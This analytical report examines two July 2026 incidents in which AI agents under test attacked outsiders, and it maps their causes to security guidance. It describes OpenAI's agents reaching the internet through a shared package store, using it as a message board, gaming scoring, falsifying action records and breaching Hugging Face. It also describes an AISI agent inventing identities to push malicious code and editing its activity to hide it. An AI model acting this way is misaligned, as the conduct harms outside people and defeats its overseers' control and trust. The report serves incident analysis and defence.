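In July 2026, AI agents attacked real people and organisations during two sets of cybersecurity tests, one run by OpenAI and the other by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Neither OpenAI nor AISI had told the agents to attack outsiders, and investigators found no outside attacker directing them. Both cases therefore appear to fit the US agencies' October definition of a control incident. They are a useful test of the consortia's guidance because investigators have described which safeguards were in place and what went wrong.

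### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test that gives an agent a known flaw in a program to exploit. The agent proves it succeeded by obtaining a piece of data called a "flag". According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity so that it could measure the models' full abilities. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, but it could download software through Artifactory, a package store hosted by OpenAI.

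Agents had been misusing the store since the spring. In May, an agent in training could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and a month later they gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked the store offline, responders discovered the agents' administrator access. They rebuilt the store, blocked the flaw behind that access and let the tests resume on 7 July.

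About 47 hours after the rebuild, agents were on the internet again. They found Hugging Face users' login credentials that were already exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the production workers that process its datasets and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents on 20 July.

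Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

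Impossible tasks were one cause. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues believe that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how this scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They also believe that OpenAI never ran such a check, and that the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

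Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none tried to. The researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident, to read the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

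The researchers did not examine how training had produced this behaviour, so the only evidence comes from OpenAI. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original program was stored, copied the program and received a reward. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure increased during training runs that contributed to the incident.

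The table compares these causes with the consortia's guidance. OpenAI did not match the causes to the frameworks, so the columns marked "inferred" are judgements, not findings.

| Contributing cause | Nearest entry (inferred) | Prescribed control | State at the time | Would it have changed the outcome? (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many tasks had no known solution | None | None | Absent | Probably, since most discussion concerned those tasks |
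| Training rewarded some cheating and probing | ASI10; AICM's AIS-13 | Alignment testing, in the AIS-13 audit guidelines | Partly present, since OpenAI had fixed most of the cheating it noticed | Possibly |
| Agents could leave messages for one another in the package store | ASI10 | Trust zones | Absent | Probably |
| Agents shared one credential for the store | CoSAI's identity paper | A separate, short-lived credential for each agent | Absent; in early July OpenAI only withdrew the shared credential from new workloads | Not by itself, since agents built a new board after losing the credential |
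| The store offered a route to the internet | Excessive agency (LLM03:2026); AIS-13 | Minimal permissions and sandboxing | Present but bypassed | Perhaps, with a second barrier behind it |
| Staff let testing continue after alarms | ASI10; AICM's SEF-07 | Monitoring, a kill switch and a response plan | Monitoring present, but staff did not stop the run in June | Probably, if testing had stayed off until staff understood the message board |
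| Nothing reviewed risky actions before they ran | T6; AICM's TVM-13 | A second model that flags departures, and guardrails | Absent by choice | Probably, according to OpenAI's own tests |

An auditor checking AIS-13 in June could have confirmed that OpenAI ran its agents in isolated environments, which is all the control requires. The isolation failed at a shared service that every sandbox could reach. To find this weakness, the auditor would have had to ask what else used that service and whether one agent could leave something there for another to read.

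Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a different kind of failure, in which OpenAI missed or did not act on several warning signs. On 27 June, its monitoring worked and responders correctly identified where the activity came from, but they seem to have been reassured to learn that it was an evaluation and not an intruder. CSA's advice to include agent misbehaviour among incident categories is aimed at this kind of mistake, although the category helps only if it comes with criteria for when staff should stop a run.

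OpenAI claims safeguards it already uses in its products would have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments, its production instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym to less than 1% of the original level. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI tested. The company also says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

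The company whose safeguards failed made these claims in hindsight, and the outside researchers' remit did not include assessing safeguards. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions, but the agents did little to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it. This openness makes the claim about reasoning plausible, but a model that expected someone to read its reasoning might be less candid.

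### The AI Security Institute's test runs

In the second case, AISI was testing seven models on two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to complete a task such as finding protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given the agents open internet access to download tools, so they did not have to break out of anything to get online. It had also switched off the developers' filters.

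In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs were not independent. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and instructions it had left online. The results therefore do not establish that Mythos 5 misbehaves in about a fifth of such tests.

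In the most serious sequence, the agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

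The institute discovered the activity on 28 July, when its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. OpenAI, by contrast, had allowed its run to continue after the alarm of 27 June.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI describes the deception as a by-product of persistence on a difficult task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe wrongly that it had to go beyond its scope to solve the task. But the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed. Out-Law reports that the institute's longer technical report lists five possible factors, and that the agents had not been told explicitly what they must not do online.

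AISI is not certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. The technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), describes the targets as "what were, in practice, real people and organisations". If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, its conduct would be weaker evidence that it is willing to deceive people, but the maintainer would still have faced the same malicious code.

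The next table again combines the investigators' account with inferred matches and outcomes.

| Contributing cause | Nearest entry (inferred) | Prescribed control | State at the time | Would it have changed the outcome? (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open internet access | Excessive agency (LLM03:2026) | Only the access the task needs | Absent by choice | Yes for most actions, if agents could download but not post |
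| The task seemed impossible in some runs | None | None | Absent | Partly, since correctly configured runs also went wrong |
| No explicit ban on targeting outsiders | CoSAI's principle of human governance | Actions that are always off limits | Absent | Uncertain |
| No live monitoring designed for the evaluation | ASI10; AICM's LOG-16 | Watchdogs and monitoring of outputs | Only general security monitoring | Probably, by ending the activity sooner |
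| Developers' filters switched off | AICM's TVM-13 | Guardrails | Absent by choice | Probably for malicious code, less clearly for false identities |
| The agent deceived people to finish its task | T7 | Human confirmation of high-risk actions | Absent at AISI | Probably, if the reviewer saw the action itself and not the agent's description |

The internet restriction would have needed careful design. A list of approved websites would probably have included GitHub, where the agent approached the maintainer, because agents download tools from it. Mandiant's assistant also leaked code through GitHub, which was an approved site. A rule that let agents download from GitHub but not create accounts or post there would have preserved most of the access they needed. AISI is now building finer network controls into its cyber ranges, as it had already done for its other evaluations.

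The two cases give conflicting evidence about the value of an explicit ban. The agents at OpenAI had clear instructions to use only one specified flaw, but spent days trying to get around them. OpenAI's later experiments suggest that its production instructions can sharply reduce such conduct, but it tested them together with its production software, so the result does not show how much the instructions contributed. A ban is easy to add, but neither case supports relying on one.

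T7 is the closest match for the agent's conduct, at least under the OWASP definition that does not require malicious input. OWASP's advice on misplaced trust, in ASI09, fits less well because most of it protects an agent's own users. A company can give its staff warnings, previews and training, but the maintainer was a stranger who had never agreed to deal with the institute's agent. Only a control on the agent's side could have kept the false identities from reaching the maintainer.

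### Is reward hacking a sufficient explanation?

OpenAI and the Cloud Security Alliance's article on cheating models both class the agents' conduct as reward hacking, and the evidence supports this. The agents tried to get a passing score without doing the task as intended, and training had sometimes rewarded them for similar cheating.

The label does not easily explain why the agents cooperated. Wijk and colleagues found agents volunteering for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. An agent interested only in its own score would have left the risk to another agent. However, some volunteers thought their own chances were already gone, so they had less to lose.

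OpenAI believes the habit began in legitimate training, where agents used an official tool to work together, and that they then kept cooperating in situations where the tool was switched off. This resembles goal misgeneralization, since rewarding cooperation through the official tool was correct. OpenAI also found that training later reinforced the improvised channels in some cases, which is closer to reward hacking. If both happened, correcting the scores would address only part of the problem. Developers would also need training tasks that forbid working with other agents.

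The published evidence does not establish that the behaviour in the AISI case was reward hacking. AISI describes an agent that used forbidden means to complete its task, but not what Anthropic rewarded during training. Calling it a sandbox escape would be wrong, because AISI says that no agent tried to break out. A company that classified both incidents as escapes might strengthen its sandboxes without restricting internet access.

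Messages from other agents also make it harder to describe these incidents as failures without hostile input. OpenAI says the breach resulted from a combination of such messages, impossible tasks and persistence. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the attack's busiest time found that 25 did so at least partly because another agent had assigned them work or because they were dividing it up. Such a message is untrusted outside content for the agent receiving it, so OWASP's prompt injection entry covers it. Filtering these messages might therefore have slowed recruitment, but it would not have stopped the agents that started the board.

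### What the failed isolation says about containment

The incidents can be read as support for containment, because the agents succeeded where the limits on them were weak. OpenAI's sandboxes shared a service that had a route to the internet, and AISI imposed almost no limit on internet use. AISI's virtual machines did keep the agents away from its other systems, although no agent attacked that barrier. OpenAI concludes that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication remain vital.

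On a less encouraging reading, narrow permissions stop an agent's mistakes but may not stop an agent that responds to a refusal by looking for a better credential, as the agents at OpenAI did repeatedly. The company blocked the flaws it knew about in early July, and the agents found another within two days. OWASP's advice to limit what a fooled agent can reach assumes that the limits will hold while the agent tries to get around them.

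The usual answer is to layer defences, and OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security objective. How much the layers help depends on whether agents can share what they learn. As an invented example, suppose 20,000 agents are running, each barrier has a flaw that any one agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding, and all the chances are independent. The probabilities that at least one agent gets out would then be as follows.

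| | One barrier | Two barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot communicate | 86% | 0.02% |
| Agents share every discovery | 86% | 75% |

If agents can't communicate, a single agent has to find both flaws. If they share discoveries, one can find the first flaw and another the second, so the extra barrier adds little. Real barriers and agents are more complicated, but the example suggests that OWASP's trust zones, which restrict communication between groups of agents, deserve higher priority than their place in a list of mitigations implies. Running fewer agents at once would also help.

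The institute's case fits the reading that containment was missing, since tighter limits on internet access would probably have prevented most of the harm it risked. The breach of Hugging Face better supports the reading that containment has limits. Better isolation would have made that breach harder, but the research model had been learning to search for gaps since at least May. OpenAI's response reflects those limits. It rebuilt its barriers, but it also stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July and now plans to intervene during training when misaligned behaviour passes set thresholds. A company that rents a model can copy the barriers but can't make the changes to training.

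### Test laboratories and ordinary companies

Both incidents happened in unusual conditions. The testers had switched off filters that customers normally have, given the agents hacking tasks and, in OpenAI's case, launched tens of thousands of agents at once. Most of the consortia's guidance is for companies that deploy applications, few of which do anything similar. The incidents therefore don't show how often an ordinary business agent would behave this way. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

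Ordinary organisations were nevertheless involved as targets. To Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were attackers. Input validation was directly relevant because, according to Axios, the intrusion began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how the company processed uploads. The agents also used an application that another company's customer had put online without requiring a login. The same event was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face, so the two companies would need different parts of the frameworks to deal with it.

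Some of the conditions at OpenAI could also arise in an ordinary business. A software company might run ten coding agents that share a package store, ticket system and folders. Its engineers could test whether one agent can leave text there that another will read and act on. They could also check that the agents' tasks are possible with the tools provided, as AISI is now doing for its evaluations.

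An agent that cannot complete its task also needs an acceptable way to stop. In the few cases where OpenAI's agents considered reporting what they had found, some decided they had no way to contact a person, though they had not looked for a way. ASI09 recommends giving users a way to report an agent's suspicious conduct. A company could give its agents a similar tool for reporting an impossible task or another agent's misconduct, and count such a report as an acceptable result when it scores their work. Neither investigation tested whether agents would use such a tool.
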